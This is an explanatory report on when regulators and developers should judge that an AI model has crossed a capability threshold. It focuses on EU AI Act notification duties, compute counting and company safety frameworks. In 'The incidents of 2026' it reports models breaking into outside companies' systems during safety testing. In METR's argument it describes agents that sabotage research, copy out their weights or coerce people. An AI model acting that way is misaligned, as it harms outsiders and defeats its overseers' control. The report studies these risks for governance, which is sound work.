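# When in an AI model's life should regulators and developers decide that it has crossed a capability threshold?

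## What a capability threshold determination is, and the points at which it can be made

A capability threshold is a level of ability, or a measurable proxy for it, at which extra duties begin to apply to an AI model or the company that built it. A statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, may set the threshold, or a company may set one in its own policy. The duties can include closer testing, tighter protection against theft, and reports to a regulator. A determination is a developer's or regulator's finding that a model has or has not crossed the threshold.

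Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set out a procedure for these determinations in an earlier version of its safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Staff tested the model and wrote a report. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then made the decision, and told the board if they meant to go ahead. They had to decide whether the company had shown well enough that the model was unlikely to cross the threshold, which is a more cautious test than asking whether it had crossed. The decision mattered because Anthropic had promised, in the first version of the policy, to pause if its safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, dates a substantially changed policy to 24 February 2026.

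### The stages of a model's life

A developer builds a model over many months and keeps changing it afterwards, so there is no obvious day on which to judge it.

A developer starts by deciding how large a model to train, collecting and cleaning the data, and reserving computing power, or "compute". Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Adding or multiplying two numbers is one FLOP, and the largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

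Next, the developer carries out the large pre-training run, feeding the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With each batch, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of this run, not with any smaller experiments before it.

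In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples and rewards it for good answers. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so its abilities can change a good deal by the end of this stage.

Company staff may then use the model for their own projects, before release or without any release. Outsiders usually know little about this internal use. The developer can release the model in two main ways. It can give customers access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published. In EU law, the relevant event is "placing on the market", the first time a company makes the model available in the EU in the course of business. The company that does so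 under its own name is the "provider".

A model can change after release. The provider may fine-tune it again or connect it to new sources of information, and the European Commission counts all such work by the provider as part of the same model's life. The Commission applies different rules to downstream modifiers, the other firms and individuals who may change the model.

### What a model can do depends on how people use it

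Four terms come up constantly in arguments about timing.

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do. A test with poor elicitation can underrate a model, which may do far better under better conditions or on a second try. The difference between what a test finds and what better elicitation would have found is called the elicitation gap. Developers can allow for this gap with a safety margin, which means acting while test results are still some distance below the threshold, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises.

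Fine-tuning is training an existing model on additional data or tasks.

Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. With scaffolding, a model can complete tasks that it could not complete on its own.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering or acting, as opposed to during training. The same model can get further on a task with more inference compute, much as an exam candidate can with more time.

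Scaffolding and extra inference compute can let a model do things it otherwise could not, without changing its weights as fine-tuning does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training techniques and inference-time compute, and less from model size. Anyone who writes a threshold therefore has to decide whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its tools. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, agree that assessments should cover the software around the model and the computing resources available at inference, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable.

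### Three kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate compute before training begins. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment. But compute is an input, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cautions that inputs are only a proxy for capabilities and that a metric that works today may work less well in a year.

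A frontier-relative threshold compares a model with the best models of its day. The Act uses one when it defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Models with these capabilities belong to the Act's top class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties of assessment, mitigation and reporting. The compute figure is thus a stand-in for the comparison with the frontier. The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change over time. To measure it, one study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes combining the results of many standard tests into a compact measure of general capability. Because the level moves, an unchanged model can be among the most advanced in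 January and well behind by December, so the result of the comparison depends on when someone makes it.

A fixed-ability threshold is defined by something dangerous that a model can do, regardless of what other models can do. The usual example is "novice uplift", help that would let someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, sets thresholds of this kind at two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Counting FLOP can't settle whether a model can do either of these things, so someone has to test it or make an informed guess.

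All three differ from a risk threshold, which concerns how likely and how severe a harm would be. Raman and colleagues write that capability often serves as an imperfect proxy for risk.

### Crossing, discovery and legal effect

A model may cross a capability threshold on one date, people may find out on another, and duties may begin on a third.

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron in a country whose law attaches duties to any model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. In March, during post-training, Heron becomes able to give that help if someone connects it to a search tool and lets it work for an hour on each problem, but nobody tries this. In May, the company's testers ask Heron single questions without giving it any tools, get poor answers, and record that the model is below the threshold. The company releases it in June. In September, a university team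 builds suitable scaffolding, and Heron guides a volunteer through a harmless task of equal difficulty. The regulator reviews the results and serves formal notice in November, and under this law the duties start that day.

Heron crossed the threshold in March, people found out in September, and the duties took effect eight months after the crossing. The company acted in good faith throughout. It could dispute the March date by arguing that Heron crossed only when the university team built the tools. The answer depends on whether the threshold applies to the model alone or to the model with tools.

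Lawmakers can choose when a provider's extra duties begin, and the EU chose different dates for different cases. Under the European Commission's reading, a provider whose model has high-impact capabilities takes on the duties as soon as the model meets that condition, which can be before anyone has made a finding. If the Commission instead designates a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision, even if the model was already dangerous.

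A developer can also learn that a model will cross a threshold before it does. One that has booked enough computing power knows that its model will pass a compute threshold, and EU law requires it to notify the Commission once it knows. Developers can forecast a model's abilities too, though less reliably. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level for biology.

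In 2026, OpenAI began taking extra precautions with its Astra model because it suspected the model had crossed a capability threshold, more than three weeks before it confirmed this. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with stricter security and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold with the right tools and access. The company released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The model's circumstances kept changing after its release. By the end of September, OpenAI (2026) had updated some of its alignment evaluations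 and added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Better evidence, less room to act

The basic difficulty is that evidence about a model improves with time while the options for acting on it run out.

| When | What there is to go on | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pre-training run | Planned compute; forecasts from earlier models | Change the plan; put security in place first |
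| During training | Tests on unfinished versions | Pause; tighten security; train differently |
| Before release | Full tests on the finished model | Delay; add safeguards; limit access |
| After release, weights kept private | Real use, incidents, newer test methods | Add filters; restrict or withdraw access |
| After release, weights public | Much the same, with a poorer view of who uses the model and how | Very little about copies that people have already downloaded |

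Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, says that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. But Recital 112 warns that compliance measures may be harder to put in place after an open-source release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers generally: if they act too early, they may impose useless or even harmful measures, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. Some of the evidence that arrives after release consists of harm that people have already suffered.

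Regulators and developers can decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold at three main points. They can decide before or during training, based on planned compute, forecasts and early tests, so that protections are ready by the time the dangerous ability exists. They can decide before release, when testers can examine a finished model that the public cannot yet use. Or they can decide repeatedly after release, treating each finding as provisional and reassessing it as the model, the tools around it and testing methods change.

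A regime can use more than one of these points. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to lighter tests at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life, a full risk assessment at least before it goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. The trigger points may be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or changes in who can use the model and with what tools. People mostly disagree about which of these checks should be able to change a company's duties, and how much the company should have to know before its duties change.

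## The EU duty to notify when a threshold is met or foreseen

Under the EU AI Act, a company that plans a training run large enough to cross the Act's compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross it. The company therefore makes the first determination, and can make it before training starts.

### How a model enters the top class

The rules cover only "general-purpose" models, those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission includes a model if its training uses more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. It excludes a model that can only play chess or transcribe speech, even if its training exceeds that figure.

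According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs to the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities must be measured with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the Commission had not yet specified when it wrote its guidelines in July 2025. It can specify them through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that can fill in or amend parts of the Act.

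Until it does, classification depends mostly on the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model above that threshold can rebut the presumption, but must supply evidence that the model does not have high-impact capabilities.

### The two-week clock

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the requirement or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that plans its training carefully will nearly always know that its model will meet the requirement before it does.

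The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 112* gives the lawmakers' reasons for this duty. Training takes "considerable planning", including reserving computing power, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, anticipate which models are coming and start talking to their providers. Some contact of this kind happens before release. In April 2026, the Commission was talking to Anthropic about models not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

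The European Commission says that, before the large pre-training run starts, the provider should estimate all the training compute that it will use. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider should notify within two weeks. If it falls short, the provider should closely monitor actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the total reaches the threshold or is going to.

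The Commission's guidelines also lower the degree of certainty that triggers the duty to notify. The Act refers to when a future crossing "becomes known", but under the guidelines a provider may have to notify once it can "reasonably foresee" that a crossing is "reasonably likely". A company that sees a 70% chance of its model crossing the threshold doesn't know that it will, but on the Commission's reading it probably ought to notify. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that waits for certainty is taking a risk.

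In its notice, the provider reports its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. It does not have to send test results. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice then have four weeks from notification to confirm a safety framework, the document that describes how they will assess and reduce systemic risks. A signatory that notifies before training therefore has to settle its framework before training starts or soon after.

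This early duty fits awkwardly with the rest of the Act. The Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizing New York Times reporting, that the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Commission's guidelines seem to bridge the gap by relying on the company's intention to market the model. In explaining how the duties would start in August 2025, the Commission expected notices from companies that were planning to train such a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". That leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers a model that its developer means to keep for internal use.

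### What goes into the total

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what does and does not count.

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and other purely diagnostic work |
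| Generating synthetic data, meaning training material that a model produces, if the data is private | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Training a "parent" model for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one |
| | Experiments that help only because engineers learn something from them |
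| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training |

The compute used to generate synthetic data also counts when the data is discarded. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it should include the compute used for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

The rules are less consistent about compute used to train earlier models. Suppose a developer already has a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If it starts a new model from those weights, it counts the whole 9 × 10^24 FLOP toward the new model's total. If it trains a new model to imitate the old one, it counts only the compute used for the new training and for generating any private data for it. The two new models could be about equally capable.

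Providers can estimate compute in two ways. One starts from the design of the model. For many large language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction about each token, and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The other method starts from the hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reach.

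Either way, the estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate before training is complete.

### One model, two notification dates

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens. Pre-training will take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Using another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers) and for generating private synthetic data would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

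If the company plans all of this from the outset, the notification period starts before training does. Suppose its engineers finish the plan on 1 March and calculate that day that the model will cross the threshold. The company must then notify the Commission by 15 March, even though the run begins in April and the total will not pass 10^25 until late summer.

Now suppose the company plans only the pre-training. Its March estimate is 9 × 10^24, so it does not have to notify, but it must keep counting the compute it uses. The model performs worse than hoped, and on 10 September the managers approve the extra work. The two-week notice period starts that day and ends on 24 September. If nobody recalculated the total that day, the period would still start once the running total passed 10^25, two-thirds of the way through the extra work.

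The finished model could be identical in both cases, but the Commission would learn of it six months later in the second. A company that wanted to delay notification might leave the later stages of its plan officially undecided. The "reasonably likely" standard limits this tactic, because a developer that put its last three models through heavy reinforcement learning would struggle to claim that it did not foresee doing the same with the fourth.

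Training can also finish before the two-week deadline for notice. In a sample calculation, the Commission assumes that a common Nvidia chip, the H100, achieves half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish the 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training in three weeks and the extra 1.5 × 10^24 in three and a half days. The company that decided in September could complete the model before sending the notice and still meet the deadline. With 100,000 chips, even the pre-training would take about two days. The guidelines require an estimate before the run but set no minimum interval between the estimate and the run, so the Commission gets early warning only if companies fix their plans well ahead.

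Given the error margin, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 when the estimate is 9 × 10^24. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The guidelines compare the estimate itself with the threshold, without a safety margin, so a provider at 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify just because its estimate might be too low.

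### The thing foreseen is computation

Read literally, Article 52 attaches the duty to high-impact capabilities themselves. The European Commission reads it more narrowly, in line with recital 112, and says providers must notify when they meet a requirement that leads to the *presumption* of high-impact capabilities. In July 2025 the Commission recognised only two such requirements, both of them amounts of computation. One was crossing 10^25 FLOP. The other applied to downstream modifiers who use more than a third of the original model's training compute to change a model that is already in the top class.

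So a developer has no duty to notify the Commission just because its forecasts show that its next model will help novices make biological weapons. If the developer plans to train that model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission may not be told about it before release. A developer planning a model with ordinary capabilities must still notify the Commission if it plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company could use distillation to train a fairly small model to imitate one of the best. If it left out the parent model's compute, as the guidelines allow, the new model could match the most capable models while staying well below the compute threshold. The model would still belong to the top class, and its provider would have the extra duties. But the guidelines don't oblige the provider to report it, and without agreed tests the provider may not realise that the model qualifies.

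The European Commission describes the duty more broadly on its AI Act Service Desk, an official help site, where it tells providers to notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". That wording would cover the distilled model. The guidelines are more careful, though, and explain that compute is the only trigger for now because the Commission has not added other benchmarks or indicators to the presumption. If a delegated act added one, such as a score on a set of standard tests, a credible forecast of that score could also start the notification period. Providers would then have a duty to report a foreseen ability, and how well they could comply would depend on how good the forecasts were.

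### Compute that a provider adds after release

The Act and the guidelines treat training after a model is on the market differently. Under Recital 111, the cumulative total of compute includes work to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment". Under the guidelines, providers should track compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", which continues after release.

Suppose the company releases the same model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and does the extra 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training six months later. If only compute before deployment counts, the model never crosses the threshold. Under the Commission's approach it does, and the company has to notify within two weeks of deciding on the extra training.

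The Commission's reading seems stronger. Article 51 itself refers to computation "used for its training" and has no cut-off at release. The recital's list of what the total *includes* need not be exhaustive, and recitals help courts interpret a law but don't add rules to it. A cut-off would also reward a company for releasing a model early and finishing the training afterwards. But the question remains open until the Court of Justice rules on it.

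Even the wider reading counts only training compute. If the company gives the model better scaffolding or more inference compute per task without changing the weights, the training total stays at 9 × 10^24, however much more the model can do.

### Arguing that a model does not belong

A provider above the threshold can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The usual argument would be that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A provider that notifies before training has no model to test, so the European Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results. These can come, for example, from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from how performance grows with size. The Commission also advises providers to describe other factors that affect capability, such as the number of parameters, the training methods, and the tools and length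 of text they expect the model to handle.

A forecast of ability thus has a legal role after all, but only as a defence.

The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason for exclusion, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider has to keep managing. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision and lets the provider respond.

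The extra duties stay in force while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. If it agrees with the provider, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

That decision is not necessarily final. The provider must notify the Commission again if any fact behind it changes substantially or is going to, or if it emerges that the Commission relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For example, the Commission might accept a provider's case partly because the model will not use tools. If the provider decides a year later to connect the model to a web browser and a code editor, it may well have to notify the Commission again, even though no new training has taken place. Unlike the first notice, this second one can be triggered by facts other than compute, but it applies only to providers who have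 already notified once and persuaded the Commission.

Another timing problem arises because the frontier keeps moving. When the Commission judges a rebuttal, it asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, taking expected capabilities into account. If a provider notifies before training, the Commission therefore compares the model's expected capabilities with those of models that already exist. A model that will be ordinary by its release may seem close to the frontier at notification, so the providers that notify earliest could face the hardest comparison.

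The Act also provides no clear way for a model to leave the systemic-risk class once newer models have surpassed it. Article 52 lets a provider rebut the classification "with its notification" and has a separate reassessment procedure for models that the Commission has designated, but it has no such procedure for models that entered the class through the compute presumption.

### Designation by the Commission

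The Commission can designate models that fall below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, go well beyond compute. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission has written that the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, concludes that the Commission seemingly has the power to designate a model that it has not evaluated.

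A designated provider must wait at least six months after the decision before asking for reassessment, and the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

The European Commission can also designate a model because its provider failed to notify the Commission as required. The provider's duties then date from when the model first met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the provider. A distilled model that matches the frontier could arguably fall under either kind of designation. If it had high-impact capabilities from the start, the duties applied from then, but if the Commission designates it as "equivalent", they begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

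### Where the duty stood in late 2026

The threshold that triggers the duty to notify was still 10^25 FLOP in the summer of 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect in July, but the consolidated text of 27 July shows no changes to Articles 51 or 52. In May 2026 the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had only the original version. No delegated act appears to have added a benchmark to the presumption.

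In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. An internal Commission note from February made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). If the Commission keeps to that order, it may change the compute threshold that triggers notification before it adds any measure of what models can do. Meanwhile, as the frontier advances and the threshold stays fixed, more providers of middling models have to notify the Commission and then argue that their models do not pose systemic risk.

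Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done this. Without a list, outsiders have no simple way to check whether the provider of a model that looks large enough has notified the Commission.

Providers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected providers who were already training or planning a qualifying model, and meant to market it after that date, to notify within two weeks. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission could designate models but not impose fines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate models and order a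 provider to withdraw one. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a ladder that starts with information requests. The Commission still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

The AI Office quickly used the lowest step, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions covered how developers stop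 people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after its public release. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close talks with them.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies, which it has not named, about copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

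None of these accounts mentions a question about whether a provider notified on time or how it counted its compute. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. The office has limited means to check this itself. Uuk puts its AI safety unit at about 40 people, while Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With a unit that size, the Commission depends heavily on companies to calculate their compute before training and report the result.

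## The case for deciding before and during training

The EU's notification rule gives regulators time to prepare for a model. Some people make a stronger case for early decisions by arguing that a model can do serious harm before anyone outside the company can buy or download it. If they are right, a company that waits until release to judge its model has already run much of the risk.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes this case. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, says that earlier efforts, including its own, concentrated on tests before public release. It thinks such tests make sense for cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the people who use them. But a dangerous AI model might hurt people even if it never leaves its developer's servers.

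### How an unreleased model can do harm

One danger is that someone steals a model's weights and runs it without the developer's filters or monitoring. METR stresses that training is harder to undo than release. A company can end the risk from use by withdrawing the model from customers or stopping its own staff from using it, but once the model is trained, its weights can be stolen even if nobody uses it. The company therefore needs security in place before it finishes training, and to know how much security it needs, it must have some idea of what the model will be able to do.

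Insiders can also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. They may have access to internal tools with fewer restrictions than the company's products. METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems.

The model itself might cause the harm. METR describes AI agents with unintended goals that sabotage research, copy their weights off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them. This matters most when a company uses a model for AI research, because the model can then affect its successors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) predicts that the near-term risk will be greatest for systems that major AI companies use heavily in-house, since these could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence about their safety. If that happened, a test just before release would come too late to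 be reliable.

A company whose models did most of its research could also pull far ahead of its rivals and of governments while its released models looked ordinary, so people who saw only those models would not know.

METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training, test for dangerous ones at least before widespread internal use, tighten security and monitoring, and disclose more about unreleased models. It points out that society already requires people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. It still considers testing before release probably necessary but insufficient.

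*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank CFG, similarly criticizes governments, describing their first AI policies as focused on the stage just before deployment. That is a little unfair to the EU and the US, which both asked for notice of large training runs.

### The incidents of 2026

Much of this was conjecture in January 2025, but in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models acted autonomously during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. A check due at release would never have applied to that model.

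Other companies then disclosed similar cases. Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It eventually described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta also confirmed a case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), as did Google, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

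These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. They are weaker evidence that deciding earlier that the model had crossed a capability threshold would have prevented the harm, because a company that had formally placed its model above a cyber threshold could still have misconfigured the test.

But a determination can change how much care a company takes before it releases a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed the Hugging Face breach and the company's suspicions about Astra. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement-learning runs, leaving some training runs and other work with tools unmonitored. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability. Once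 it decided that Astra might be Critical, it began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold.

Cyber testers also have to decide how securely to contain a model before they know whether it can break into real systems, because they find that out by letting it try. They must therefore either forecast what the model can do or assume the worst.

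### Training compute as a first filter

Before training there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The compute figure is available before training and easy to calculate, and the firms that supply the computing power can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, the threshold also mostly spares small developers. Capability tests and risk estimates measure danger better, but nobody can carry them out easily or early enough to use them as a first filter.

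Heim and Koessler propose that a model that crosses a compute threshold should get regulatory attention and further tests, which would help determine the safeguards it needs. They consider compute too crude a proxy to settle that question by itself. Regulators could still require some precautions based on compute alone, provided that they can lift them later if the model turns out to be harmless.

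This means that wrongly flagging a harmless model early places a fairly small burden on its developer, who does some unnecessary paperwork and testing. The opposite mistake is worse, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never get the closer look. Heim and Koessler accept that this can happen, and that better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more dangerous models over time.

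The part of their proposal that counts only pre-training compute is now outdated. They excluded fine-tuning partly because it used so little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training figure and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14% in the cases they knew. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating a single reinforcement-learning run as big enough to announce and put on hold. A filter that ignored such runs could miss a lot, and the European Commission's practice of counting all training that contributes to a model's abilities now looks better.

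The United States briefly had a filter of this kind. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Companies had to report ongoing and planned development work, the measures protecting the weights, and the results of red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order fit METR's argument better than the EU rule does. It required companies to report on the security of a model's weights at the stage when theft first becomes possible. The reporting duty also applied to developing a model, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the model for internal use.

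### Checks while the model is training

A regulator that is notified of a planned training run knows which run to watch, but someone has to test the model during training to learn what it can do at each stage.

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree under Measure 1.2 to run light tests on their models at trigger points they choose. They must describe and justify these trigger points in their safety frameworks. The tests can be automated and needn't meet the Code's full standards for model evaluations. If a test turns up something worrying, the company should assess the model more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full risk assessment straight away.

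METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to satisfy the Code, though METR does not present it as an ideal policy. The imaginary company tests its model

- at every doubling of effective compute
- after each phase of post-training
- before it gives more teams access or gives the model new tools
- before it relies on the model for significant internal operations
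- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer uses twice the compute with methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

The increase in compute that triggers a new test makes a large difference. Suppose a company's last fully tested model used 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, and it now plans a 100-day run, at a steady pace, that will use ten times as much. If it tests each time effective compute quadruples, it tests only on day 40, because the next test would come at sixteen times the earlier model's compute. If it tests at every doubling, it tests on days 20, 40 and 80. The longest stretch without a test falls from 60 days to 40, and the last test comes 20 days before the run ends.

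METR's example also sets different requirements for different stages. One risk tier covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that can stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must also check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. The company therefore has to judge the same threshold twice, first from a forecast and later from tests.

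### How companies changed their timing rules

Anthropic has published a timing rule for longer than most developers, and has loosened it twice.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute that calls for tests | Fourfold | Fourfold | None |
| Time limit | Three months | Six months' worth of post-training enhancements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
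| Buffer below the threshold | Sixfold | Informal estimates | No figure |
| If safeguards are not ready | No further training or deployment | No further training or deployment | Delay only in certain scenarios |

The original sixfold buffer was large enough to cover the gap between tests. Tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering the warning at one test, have four times the effective compute by the next, and still need 1.5 times as much again. In the 100-day example, the model could reach the dangerous level on day 60, and the test on day 40 would leave 20 days to react.

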